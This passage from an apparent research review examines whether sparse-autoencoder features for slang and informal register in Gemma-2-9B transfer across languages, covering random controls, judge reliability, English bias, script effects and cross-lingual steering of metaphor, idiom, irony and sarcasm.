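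Random features are an easy control to beat because many barely affect the output. Arad and colleagues amplified randomly sampled features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and measured how much more likely the model became to write the words each feature promotes. On their scale, which runs up to about 1, roughly 60% of the features scored below 0.01. A typical set of ten would therefore contain only about four features with a noticeable effect, probably on subjects unrelated to formality.

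Rescaling the average also steers each random feature less strongly than each core feature. Ten random decoder vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so each one receives about 0.316 times the steering strength, compared with 0.487 for a core feature. A stricter control would use features that are unrelated to slang but influence the output as strongly as the core does.

### Whether the text stays intact

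*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) describes a general risk that steering moves a vector into the right region along the intended dimension but leaves it in an unnatural region along others. The model would then have to continue from an internal state unlike any that ordinary text produces.

To check whether steering damaged the text, Kialy and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text. They used Gemma and two outside models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for eight languages and DictaLM 2.0 for Hebrew. At steering strengths from −150 to 100, median perplexity under the outside models stayed below 25 for most languages. Between −50 and 50, it was no more than twice its unsteered value.

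These medians rule out widespread collapse, but a median can stay low even if a third of the completions are broken. The researchers also excluded completions with a perplexity above 10,000, which are the empty or degenerate ones. Repetition is highly predictable, so a completion that repeats one word can have a low perplexity. Arad and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they steered a feature too strongly.

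About 90% of completions stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English. Kialy and colleagues read completions by hand and found that they often contained slang that exists only in the target language. If the direction only made English slang more likely, we would expect the model to borrow or translate English expressions. Native slang is therefore some of the best evidence that the effect works through the model's knowledge of each language. But this observation comes from reading examples, and counting native, borrowed and translated slang at each strength would show how typical it is.

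### How well the judge measures formality

All the steering results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Using a language model as the judge was reasonable, given the alternatives. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) compared three formality judges on sentences that human annotators had rated as clearly formal or clearly informal. GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, classified 98% of them correctly. An existing multilingual classifier labelled every sentence as formal, so it was right only 17.5% of the time.

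Steered completions are harder to judge, because many of them are neither clearly casual nor clearly formal. Kialy and colleagues had one fluent speaker per language rate 30 completions in English, Hebrew, Russian and German. The speakers were the researchers or people they knew. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 in German but only 0.37 in Russian. The first version of the paper gave a single figure of 0.62 for all four languages, which hid this difference.

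With 30 completions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.90 for the German figure and 0.01 to 0.64 for the Russian one. The German judge is therefore clearly useful, but the Russian one might be anything from almost worthless to fairly good.

The Russian figure also sits awkwardly with the steering result. Suppose that the judge's errors have nothing to do with steering strength. Then

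$$r(\text{judge},\alpha) = r(\text{judge},\text{true formality}) \times r(\text{true formality},\alpha)$$

The last term cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. In Russian the left side is −0.505, so the judge's scores must correlate with true formality at 0.505 or more. Yet they correlate with the human ratings at only 0.37. Both numbers can be right if the human ratings are noisy enough to correlate with true formality at no more than about 0.73. The small sample could also be unrepresentative. If neither explanation holds, the assumption is false, and the judge's scores reflect something else that changes with steering, such as enthusiasm. A second rater for each language would help distinguish these explanations, because the agreement between two people shows how noisy human ratings are.

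No one compared the judge with human raters in the other five held-out languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) finds this gap is common. Of 33 studies that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, 23 checked them against people or known answers in at least one language, but often in English or other well-resourced languages, where checks were least needed. The survey recommends human checks on a sample in every target language.

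Results from other tasks justify that advice. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five language models the same correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked for a verdict or a grade. Agreement between a model's judgments in different languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and was especially low for languages with little training data. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent of the five, but it did worse with grades from 1 to 5 than with yes-or-no verdicts, and a formality score from 0 to 1 is more like a grade. Fu and Liu did not test formality, and they did not include Georgian or Amharic.

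Some such errors would leave the transfer result intact. If the judge scored every Thai sentence 0.1 too low, the correlation in Thai would be unchanged, because it depends only on how Thai completions score relative to one another. Random errors would weaken the correlation, so the real effect would be larger than the measured one. Only errors that grow or shrink with steering strength could create a false effect. The judge's weaknesses therefore make it hard to compare Japanese with Amharic, but they cast less doubt on the claim that steering has an effect in both.

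The scoring instructions may introduce one error of that kind. They define the bottom of the scale as "very informal, casual, slang, colloquial" and the top as "very formal, professional, academic". An excited but grammatically polite sentence has no obvious place on this scale. If steering makes completions more excited and the judge treats excitement as casual, the score will fall steadily even when the forms of address stay polite.

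### Features that two languages share

In their second transfer test, Kialy and colleagues steered each source language with the features that rank in the top 20 for the other two source languages but not for that language. The correlations at layer 20 were between −0.72 and −0.77.

The two-language sets therefore steer formality more consistently than the shared core, whose correlations at the same layer are between −0.40 and −0.51. The two methods seemed about equally strong in the first version, but the core's correlations have since weakened, while those of the two-language sets have not changed.

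A difference in the range of steering strengths could produce part of such a gap, because a wider range raises the correlation even if each unit of steering has the same effect. The appendix with the two-language results does not list the strengths. The published significance levels are a clue to the number of completions. The revised level, below $10^{-19}$, is consistent with the 120 completions of the main test, but the first version gave a level below $10^{-39}$ for the same correlations, which would require about 240.

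But a modest difference in range would not be enough to explain the gap. If the core's effect is linear, extending the main test to 150 would strengthen its English correlation only from −0.506 to about −0.57. To match the two-language sets, the range would need to be about 1.8 times as wide for English, 2.1 times for Russian and 2.8 times for Hebrew, and the text would become incoherent long before that.

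Dilution is a better explanation, because only about half of the core features promote recognisably casual words and the average gives the other half equal weight. The two-language sets may be much smaller. In the published top-ten lists, only features 115163 and 97003 appear for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. For two features with a cosine of 0.15, rescaling would give each about 0.76 times the steering strength, compared with 0.49 for each feature in the core. Feature 115163 also promotes casual English words, so steering strongly along it should produce casual text.

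Another possibility is that SAEs split one concept across several features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, researchers steered Gemma-2-2B with the 100 features that ranked highest for a behaviour. When they replaced the lower half of this set with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, some of the new sets worked better. They explain this by noting that several features with similar directions can represent parts of one concept, and that some of these rank low although they steer well. A feature outside the English top 20 could therefore point in nearly the same direction as one inside it, in which case removing a language's own top features would not remove the shared direction.

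Kialy and colleagues conclude that the signal for informal register extends well beyond the three-language core, and the steering results support this. The core remains good evidence that some features detect slang in all three languages. But it has no special role in controlling casual writing, because features outside a language's top 20 steer that language's formality at least as well. The number of features common to all the lists may therefore be a poor measure of how much of the machinery for producing casual text the languages share.

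The two-language test doesn't show whether the effect comes from register or enthusiasm. Feature 88782 ranks in the top ten for English and Russian but not for Hebrew. Unless it ranks just outside the Hebrew top ten, it belongs to the set used to steer Hebrew. The words it promotes include *awesome*, *amazing*, *terrific* and *gorgeous*, which express strong approval and are not all casual. This set may therefore lower the formality score partly by adding enthusiasm.

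### Tests that are still missing

Kialy and colleagues show that adding the core is enough to lower the formality score. They have not shown that the model needs the core to write casually, or that features found in only one language would fail to transfer. Three further experiments would narrow the possible explanations:

| Experiment | If the core is a distinct, shared representation of register | If it is not |
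|---|---|---|
| Steer each language with features found on only one other language's list | Much weaker effects than with the core | Effects as strong as with the core |
| Set the core features to zero while the model writes casual text | The text becomes more formal in every language | The text stays casual |
| Steer with features for enthusiasm, or for a topic such as parties | Formality changes little when register features are left alone | Formality falls about as much as with the core |

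The first experiment needs no new data, because the lists of single-language features already exist. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes researchers using SAE features to influence one language at a time, so a feature's effect can be specific to a language. If Hebrew-only features made Thai text casual, the sharing would extend beyond the features that appear on every list, either because separate features have similar directions or because later layers process them similarly. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret unless the same features could steer Hebrew, since some features that detect slang may have no steering effect.

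The neutral openings produce little slang, so a good test of ablating the core would instead ask for a message to a close friend or continue a casual conversation. It would also separately ablate an equal number of other slang features for comparison. If the text stayed casual without the core, other features might have compensated for its loss, which the success of the two-language sets makes likely.

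The third experiment matters most for interpreting the result, because concepts other than register can also transfer across languages. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* cites a study by Riemenschneider and Frank in which activating neurons for a concept in one language led a model to write about that concept in another. An enthusiasm direction found in English would probably make Thai text more enthusiastic, so transfer to Thai doesn't show which concept is being transferred. A fair comparison would require directions that change the output by similar amounts.

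### What transfer to a held-out language means

Gemma's training data included all six held-out languages, and the model must have learned their casual vocabulary from it. Adding a direction at layer 20 could not supply a Georgian slang word that the model hadn't learned. The experiment can still show that a direction found with three languages connects to what the model learned about six others.

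The transfer to Thai is still difficult to reconcile with strictly separate memorisation. If the model stored Thai slang with no connection to slang in other languages, there would be no reason for a direction built from English, Hebrew and Russian to make Thai more casual. The random control makes an accidental effect unlikely, but German is the only held-out language with both that control and a human check of the judge. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest in German, which is also the held-out language closest to English.

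Kialy and colleagues collected slang and literal uses only in the source languages, so we don't know how active the core is on Thai or German slang. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same features when it reads slang in the held-out languages. The core could be inactive on Thai slang and still influence Thai output, if its direction triggers a process in later layers that leads to casual writing in any language.

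A direction can also control behaviour while representing more than the concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied relations such as "opposite of" in four models. They built one kind of vector from the attention heads that did most to cause correct answers, and another from the heads that represented a relation most consistently across question formats and languages. The top ten heads for each kind had at most one in common.

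Their tests with the opposite of *salty* show the difference. A causal vector taken from English examples made Llama-3.1-70B much more likely to answer *sweet*. One taken from French examples promoted pieces of French words, and one taken from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket. The more consistent vectors promoted *sweet* in all three cases. Generally, though, they had smaller effects than causal vectors taken from examples in the same format as the test.

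Researchers could make a similar comparison for informal register by deriving one direction each from the English, Hebrew and Russian data and using each to steer the same Thai sentences. If all three changed the probabilities of the next Thai words in similar ways, the directions would transfer much the same concept to Thai. If each lowered the formality score but made different words more likely, the model would have several ways of producing casual Thai, and researchers could not distinguish them by the drop in formality alone.

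## English, script and the SAE as alternative explanations

A direction that makes Thai more casual could still represent casual English, with later layers turning its effect into Thai. The SAE could also introduce English bias, because it uses one dictionary for every language and learned that dictionary mostly from English text. Differences in script could instead hide features that languages share.

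### The words a feature promotes

Much of the evidence for an English bias comes from the words that features promote. To find them, researchers take the model's last step, in which an output matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and apply it directly to a feature's decoder vector. They call this vocabulary projection:

$$s_i = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix, and $s_i$ holds one score per token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote if its direction reached the output unchanged. But a direction added at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B passes through 21 more layers, which can strengthen, weaken or redirect it.

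Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how informative these word lists are. They looked for features whose top tokens resembled one another and whose scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about 26% of the features in Gemma-2-9B qualified, with fewer in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. The percentage depends on the thresholds they chose, but unreadable lists are clearly common. For the features that qualified, the lists predicted a real effect. In 88% to 100% of pairs at each layer tested, setting a qualifying feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than setting a comparable non-qualifying feature to zero did. The slang features have not been tested this way.

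For the two highest-scoring core features in *A Universal Vibe?*, 19 of the 20 top tokens are English, including *dudes*, *vibes* and *swag*. Features not on the English slang list also promote English words. For example, feature 115163 promotes *gonna*, and the Russian feature 3598 promotes *amazing*.

### English in the output step or in the representation

Kialy and colleagues attribute these English lists to a bias in the output matrix. If they are right, the model's representation of informality could be neutral between languages, with English dominating only when the model converts vectors into tokens.

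How Gemma splits words makes this plausible. The 968 English slang uses in the data take 977 tokens, so nearly every English slang word is a single token, while Hebrew and Russian slang words average almost 1.9 tokens each. Vocabulary projection ranks single tokens, so it can rank *dudes* first but cannot show a Hebrew word that the model splits in two. Even a language-neutral feature might therefore seem to promote English slang.

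Feature 115163 supports this reading less than it first appears to. Its English score of zero means that it is equally active on slang and literal uses, not that it is inactive in English. Many of the literal English sentences come from film subtitles, where people talk casually whether or not they use slang. A feature for casual talk in general could be active on slang and literal sentences alike, score zero and still promote *gonna*. Kialy and colleagues don't report the feature's activity rates in English, but anyone could measure them because the SAE is public.

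The rival explanation is that the representation itself is organised around English. Kialy and colleagues write that the shared features may work partly as an "English-anchored hub". During steering, the model sometimes switched languages, mostly to English, which fits this explanation. More than 95% of completions stayed in the intended language in Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and more than 80% did in each of the other languages. The overall figure was about 90%, so if English completions almost never switched, German, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic must have switched in roughly 15% to 18% of cases on average.

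Switches to English were also more common when the researchers steered towards casual language than towards formal language. Steering strength cannot explain this, because the maximum was 150 for formal language and only 100 for casual language. The casual direction therefore seems to partly encode English. However, a bias in the output matrix could have the same effect, and so could ordinary speech habits. Casual Hindi, for example, often includes English words, so language-identification software might classify it as English. Separating completions that mix languages from those entirely in English would show how much this mixing contributes. Recalculating the formality scores without the switched completions would show whether casual English accounts for part of the measured effect.

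The revised results show no sign of stronger steering in languages closer to English, contrary to another prediction of a simple hub. The correlation between steering strength and formality at layer 20 is −0.458 in German, compared with −0.508 in Japanese and −0.499 in Thai. These differences are within the noise for 120 completions per language.

The depth of the steering layer may matter too. In the three models that Qian and Scherrer studied, the switch to English came 41% to 56% of the way through the model's layers. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is about 48% of the way through, while layer 9 is at 21%. If Gemma-2-9B follows the same pattern, layer 20 is close to where a default towards English begins. Comparing the number of switches when steering at each layer would test this.

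### A test that bypasses the output matrix

To decide between the two readings, researchers could compare directions inside the model without using the output matrix or the SAE. For each language, they would subtract the average residual stream vector on literal uses from the average on slang uses, calculating the difference within each word first. This would give an English direction $e$, a Hebrew direction $h$ and a Russian direction $r$. If Hebrew and Russian were connected only through English, then

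$$\cos(h,r) = \cos(h,e)\,\cos(r,e)$$

For example, if Hebrew and Russian each had a cosine of 0.6 with English and were related only through English, their cosine with each other would be 0.36. If all three languages shared a neutral concept equally, every pair would have a cosine of about 0.6. A result near 0.36 would therefore favour English as the hub, while one near 0.6 would suggest that the English word lists come from the output matrix or the SAE. The researchers should repeat the comparison without the words for "fire" and "bomb", which could raise the cosine between Hebrew and Russian for reasons unrelated to register.

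A second experiment would test which part of the steering direction has the effect. If $g$ is a unit-length direction that pushes the model towards writing English, researchers can remove it from the steering direction $v$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

If $v'$ still makes Thai casual but causes fewer switches, the English component is not needed for the casual register. If its effect on formality largely disappears, casual Thai depends on the link to English. $v'$ should be rescaled to length 1 so that the comparison doesn't simply reflect weaker steering.

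It would be better to calculate $g$ from average vectors than from SAE features. Qian and Scherrer found that the 50 most relevant features could reconstruct 80% of the squared length of their English-switch direction at layer 13 of Gemma-3-4B. This fell to 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happened, and was back to 76% by layer 17. An SAE could therefore miss much of the English component at the layers where it matters most.

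### What the SAEs were trained on

Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on text from the same distribution as the training data of Gemma 1, the previous generation of the model. For the instruction-tuned model's SAEs, they used the same documents, formatted as user messages. The training data for these SAEs therefore included only as much casual conversation as ordinary documents contain.

Of the kinds of text Lieberum and colleagues tested, their SAEs performed best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest that the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because Gemma 1's training data was mostly English. Parliamentary debate is also an unusual kind of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Neither study reports how accurately the SAEs reconstruct Hebrew or Russian slang.

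In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the language of the SAEs' training data. For both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on Wikipedia text divided evenly among 21 languages. The two sets had the same architecture, settings and number of training steps. The 21 languages included Russian, German, Japanese and Hindi, but not Hebrew, Thai, Georgian or Amharic.

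Al Ghussin and colleagues argue that features common in English dominate an English-only dictionary, while rare features specific to other languages are weak or missing. This happens because a direction that hardly ever occurs in the training text adds little to the total reconstruction error, so giving it an entry barely reduces that error. Their evidence is that multilingual SAEs give better control over a model's output language, but they don't count the missing features.

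For each language, they subtracted the average SAE activations on the other languages from the average on that language, and used the difference for steering. They then prompted the model to translate into one language while steering it towards another. These are the results at layers that their selection method favoured:

| Model and layer | Training text of the SAE | Output in the steered language | Translation quality (COMET) |
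|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.2% | 73.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.9% | 71.6 |

The gains from training the SAE on multilingual text are small. On Gemma, the multilingual SAE improved language control by about 2 points. On Llama, it improved translation quality but made the output less likely to be in the steered language. The gain was somewhat larger for summaries on Gemma, where the share in the steered language rose from 42.9% to 48.3%. The English-only SAE also did better than Gemma Scope at layer 14, so most of Gemma Scope's disadvantage there must come from something other than a lack of multilingual text.

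An English-only dictionary can therefore represent differences between languages well enough to steer with them. This is only limited evidence that it can represent slang, because every token of a Russian text carries information about the language, while slang uses of *ogon'* are rare even in Russian. The SAEs were also trained briefly, on about 123 million tokens each, compared with 8 billion for the Gemma Scope SAEs used to study slang.

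### How an English-heavy dictionary could change the count

Suppose that a model has separate directions for casual English and casual Hebrew, and that the SAE has an entry only for the English one. Let the threshold for activity be 0.5 and let a Hebrew slang word have a vector of length 2 along the Hebrew direction. The encoder value is then twice the cosine between the two directions:

| Cosine between the directions | Encoder value | Result in the count | Squared length that the entry captures |
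|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Active, so it can count as shared | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Inactive, so no sharing is visible | 0% |

In the first case, the dictionary inflates the count because the SAE has no better entry for Hebrew slang, so the English one activates even though the reconstruction misses three quarters of the vector's squared length. The score used by Kialy and colleagues ignores activation strength, so it doesn't reflect the poor fit. In the second case, the count is too low because the threshold removes the similarity entirely, although a cosine of 0.2 is well above chance for random directions in this model.

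Plentiful English text could also lower the count through feature splitting. Narrow features for hip-hop slang or online comments could fill the English top 100 and displace broader ones that also work in Russian.

The Hebrew results look like those of an SAE that fits Hebrew poorly. Four of the ten features that score highest for Hebrew slang at layer 20 are active on at least 29% of literal Hebrew uses. In the English top ten, no feature is active on more than 25% of literal English uses, and the Russian maximum is 9%. The SAE may lack features specific to Hebrew slang, so the top ten includes features that are active on many kinds of Hebrew text. Mislabelled sentences and the small number of Hebrew words could also contribute.

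The SAE's dictionary could even make a language-neutral concept look English. If the casual speech in an SAE's training data is mostly English, training does little to separate the casual tone from the English words that accompany it. A single decoder vector could then combine both and promote *dudes*, even if the model represents tone and language separately. This would explain the English word lists without any bias toward English in the model's output matrix or in its representation of register.

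Andrylie and colleagues studied SAEs trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other languages in the study, so more English in the training text doesn't simply produce more English features. Related European languages may share many features, while a language missing from that text may have features that respond to almost anything written in it. Either would affect the count of language-specific features, regardless of what the model itself does.

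Al Ghussin and colleagues released their SAEs, so researchers could repeat the slang count on each set. If the core is smaller with the multilingual dictionary, that would suggest that English entries had been substituting for missing ones. A larger core would mean that the English dictionary had missed shared features. The existing SAEs would allow this comparison only for English and Russian, and Wikipedia contains little slang. Training new SAEs on balanced casual text that includes Hebrew would allow a better comparison.

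These problems affect steering less than counting. Researchers can get a poor direction from a dictionary, but the model still determines what happens when they add it. An inflated count cannot by itself explain why steering with the core makes Thai text more casual.

### Script and language identity

English, Hebrew and Russian have different alphabets, so shared letters cannot explain why one feature tracks slang in all three. Loanwords such as Russian *треш* (*tresh*), from English *trash*, could still connect them. In general, differences in script are more likely to hide shared features than to create them.

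Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by using software to convert sentences from other scripts into Latin letters. They studied four Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma-2-9B. They identified the units (SAE features or single MLP neurons) most selective for each language, separately for native and romanised text, using the entropy method that SAE-LAPE adapts for SAE features.

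The native and romanised versions of a language activated very different units. Their overlap, measured as shared units divided by all units on either list, was typically below 0.3. Romanised text had almost no overlap with English either, so the models weren't treating Latin letters as English. The pattern persisted in the 8B and 9B models, which translated romanised text much better than the small ones, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain it.

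Verma and colleagues call the two sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of that range, since two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.3 share 46% of their units. Still, changing the script reduced the overlap far more than changing the word order did. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese.

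These results don't show that features for slang also depend on script, because the selection method excludes the most relevant candidates. It keeps units that are active mainly in one language, so it would reject a feature that responded equally to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Script is also one of the best clues to language identity. Devanagari letters suggest Hindi regardless of what the words mean, so many units selective for Hindi may really detect Devanagari. Script doesn't help distinguish slang from literal uses of a word, since both have the same letters.

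*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) instead selected features by content and used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The features activated by the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. But features with labels describing a meaning missed that meaning more often in Serbian Cyrillic than in Serbian Latin, and up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. The gap grew with depth. A feature that looks like a general slang feature in English may therefore be much less reliable in another script.

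### Testing slang in a second script

Researchers could test the core directly by romanising the Russian data. "Этот фильм — огонь" would become "Etot film — ogon'", with the same words, meaning and order. After checking that the model still understands which sense of *ogon'* the sentence uses, they would measure how often each core feature is active on slang and literal uses in both scripts. For a feature that distinguishes the two senses in Cyrillic, the main outcomes would be:

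| Romanised slang | Romanised literal use | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | The feature tracks slang in both scripts |
| Inactive | Inactive | The feature depends on Cyrillic |
| Active | Active | The feature responds to romanised text itself |

The last outcome would need careful interpretation because people often romanise Russian or Hindi in chats and text messages, so Latin letters may themselves make a sentence casual. A real register feature could then also be active on the literal uses, which would lower its slang score even though it was working correctly. Researchers should report both activity rates, not just the difference. They could also romanise official documents to test whether the feature is active on formal text in Latin letters.

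Hindi would add a held-out language to the test, but someone would first have to build a set of Hindi words with literal and slang senses. Hebrew already has such a set, but Hebrew is harder to romanise because its ordinary spelling leaves out most vowels. Replacing each letter would produce strings that nobody writes, and adding the vowels requires knowing the word.

Serbian would avoid most of these problems. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) describes its two scripts as about equally common in everyday life, so neither should make a sentence casual. The model also splits the two versions of a sentence into entirely different tokens, so a feature active on both cannot depend on particular tokens. A slang version of this design would need a new list of Serbian words with two senses, and separate results for each layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites evidence that middle layers briefly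 represent text in romanised form before the model produces another script, so the two versions might be closer there than in early or late layers.

The comparison would also help explain the English hub. If the core tracked slang equally well in both Serbian scripts, its connection to English would not depend on Latin letters. If it tracked slang much better in the Latin script, the sharing would depend partly on script, and counts based on Hebrew and Russian would probably understate how much English shares with languages that use its alphabet.

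## Figurative language, emotion, toxicity and politeness

Slang is one of several kinds of language that depend on a particular community. Idioms rarely keep their meaning when translated word for word, people in different countries take offence at different words, and Hindi speakers must choose between a respectful and a plain verb form where English has only one. If models also share part of their representation of idioms, offensive language and politeness across languages, a small shared core for slang is less surprising.

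### Steering metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

The closest parallel to the slang experiments is a study of figurative language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether, for example, a direction for metaphor found in Chinese makes a model write more metaphors in English. They studied metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

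They did not use an SAE. For each language $g$ and figure $c$, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over up to 500 figurative examples, subtracted the average over literal image captions in the same language, and rescaled the difference to length 1:

$$v_{g,c} = \frac{\mu(\text{figurative}_{g,c}) - \mu(\text{literal}_{g})}{\lVert \mu(\text{figurative}_{g,c}) - \mu(\text{literal}_{g}) \rVert}$$

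The researchers then asked the model to continue a new literal caption, without mentioning style. While the model read the prompt, they added the direction at every token in one layer. The added vector was as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer, which is a strong intervention. For a caption about a boy who has just hit a baseball, Llama with a Spanish idiom direction wrote that he "grinned from ear to ear". A separate language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each output contained the intended figure of speech. It agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 outputs, all in English or Chinese.

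There were 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure. On average, steering with another language's direction raised the share of outputs containing the figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and there was a significant decrease in six. The last column below averages the published gains from steering each language with its own direction:

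| Figure | No steering | Another language's direction | Gain (points) | Gain with own direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The idiom row is the most surprising, because idioms are among the most language-specific expressions, yet a direction from another language gives about four fifths of the gain from the language's own direction. The Spanish direction made the model more likely to use an idiom in English, and the model used an English idiom rather than a Spanish one. Slang steering seems to work in a similar way, since in *A Universal Vibe?* it lowered formality in all six held-out languages, often through native slang.

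The small gain for sarcasm is weak evidence that sarcasm is specific to each language, because a language's own direction barely produces sarcasm either. A plain description of a photograph offers little material for sarcasm. In a small English test with Qwen3-8B, increasing the steering strength by half left sarcasm at zero and made 72% of the scored outputs incoherent.

Even at the standard strength, the share of outputs with low coherence rose from 1.5% to 20.9% across the cross-lingual tests of Qwen3-8B. The share that contained the figure of speech and were at least partly coherent also rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%, so incoherent text doesn't account for the effect.

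### Good sources and poor targets

In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by 18.9 points on average, the most of any source. Directions from the other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.6 points. German directions raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points on average, while directions from other languages raised the rate in German by an average of 19.4 points.

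Bengali's lead as a source is partly due to how the averages are calculated. Bengali responds least as a target, and its average as a source leaves out that weak result because no language is tested as its own target. With idiom, metaphor and irony weighted equally, Bengali's gain as a source is 9.7 points above the average for all six languages. Fitting a separate effect for each source and each target reduces that lead to 7.3 points, and Bengali is still the best source.

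A more likely reason for the asymmetry is that Qwen3-8B represents Bengali figures of speech better than it writes them. When asked outright for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. Steering Bengali with directions from other languages also worked better in Ministral, with gains of 4.4 to 8.7 points. The judge may have missed some Bengali figures of speech, since its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on labelled examples of metaphor was 75.8% in Bengali and at least 86% in every other language.

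This suggests a way to test whether slang steering looked weak in Amharic only because the model writes casual Amharic badly. Researchers could collect slang and literal uses of Amharic words, derive a direction from them and use it to steer English text. If the English became more casual, the model would have connected Amharic slang to slang in other languages, even if it writes casual Amharic badly.

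### Splitting a direction into a mean and a residual

To find out what the languages have in common, Liu and colleagues split each language's direction in two. For a target language $t$, they added up the directions for the same figure in the other languages and rescaled the sum to length 1:

$$\bar v_t = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{g \neq t} v_g\Big)$$

This is the mean direction, and it uses no data from language $t$. They then removed from language $t$'s own direction the part that lies along the mean, and rescaled what was left:

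$$r_t = \mathrm{norm}\big(v_t - (v_t \cdot \bar v_t)\,\bar v_t\big)$$

The residual is what remains of the target language's direction after removing its part along the mean direction of the other languages, rescaled to length 1. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and two other languages, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is (1.6, 0), so the mean direction is (1, 0) after rescaling. If the target language's direction is (0.6, 0.8), its part along the mean is (0.6, 0). Removing that leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1).

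| Direction added | Push along the first axis | Push along the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| The language's own | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the others | 1 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 1 |

If only the first axis made text figurative, the mean would work better than the language's own direction, and the residual would have no effect. If only the second axis did, the residual would work best, because rescaling gives it more of that axis than the language's own direction has.

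The results are closer to the first case. Six languages and four models give 24 averages over the figures of speech. The mean direction matched or beat the language's own in 15 of them, while the residual was weaker than the language's own in all 24. These are the rates for Qwen3-8B:

| Target language | No steering | Own direction | Mean of the others | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
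| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |

The residual often still has an effect. Across the 88 combinations of model, language and figure, it did better than no steering in 52, the same in 8 and worse in 28. The strongest case is Italian metaphor in Qwen3-8B, where the residual raised the rate by 48.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the mean and 55.8 for the full Italian direction. In English, the residual for metaphor lowered the rate by 7.6 points.

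The residual is at right angles to the average of the other languages, but not necessarily to each of them, so it would be a mistake to call it language-specific. In the example above, the residual (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.6 with one of the other languages and −0.6 with the other. An Italian residual could likewise contain something that Italian shares with Spanish but not with Chinese.

The residual also mixes differences between languages with differences between datasets. The Italian metaphors come from an archive compiled by experimental linguists and the English ones from an unrelated collection, so Italian metaphor may stand out because of how people chose the examples. Averaging over as many as five datasets also cancels some of their peculiarities, so the mean could beat a language's own direction only because it is a less noisy estimate of a shared direction.

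Even with these reservations, the split can detect sharing that a count of identical features would miss. For slang, it would show how much of the Hebrew direction for informal use lies along the average of the English and Russian directions, and whether the remainder alone can make Hebrew text casual.

### How specific the shared direction is

A direction can be shared across languages without representing the concept it is labeled with. Liu and colleagues checked this for English and Chinese by steering with directions for the wrong figures of speech. For metaphor, for example, they averaged the other languages' directions for idiom, irony and sarcasm.

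| Direction added | Outputs with the intended figure |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Mean direction for the intended figure | 25.3% |
| Mean direction for the other figures | 22.8% |

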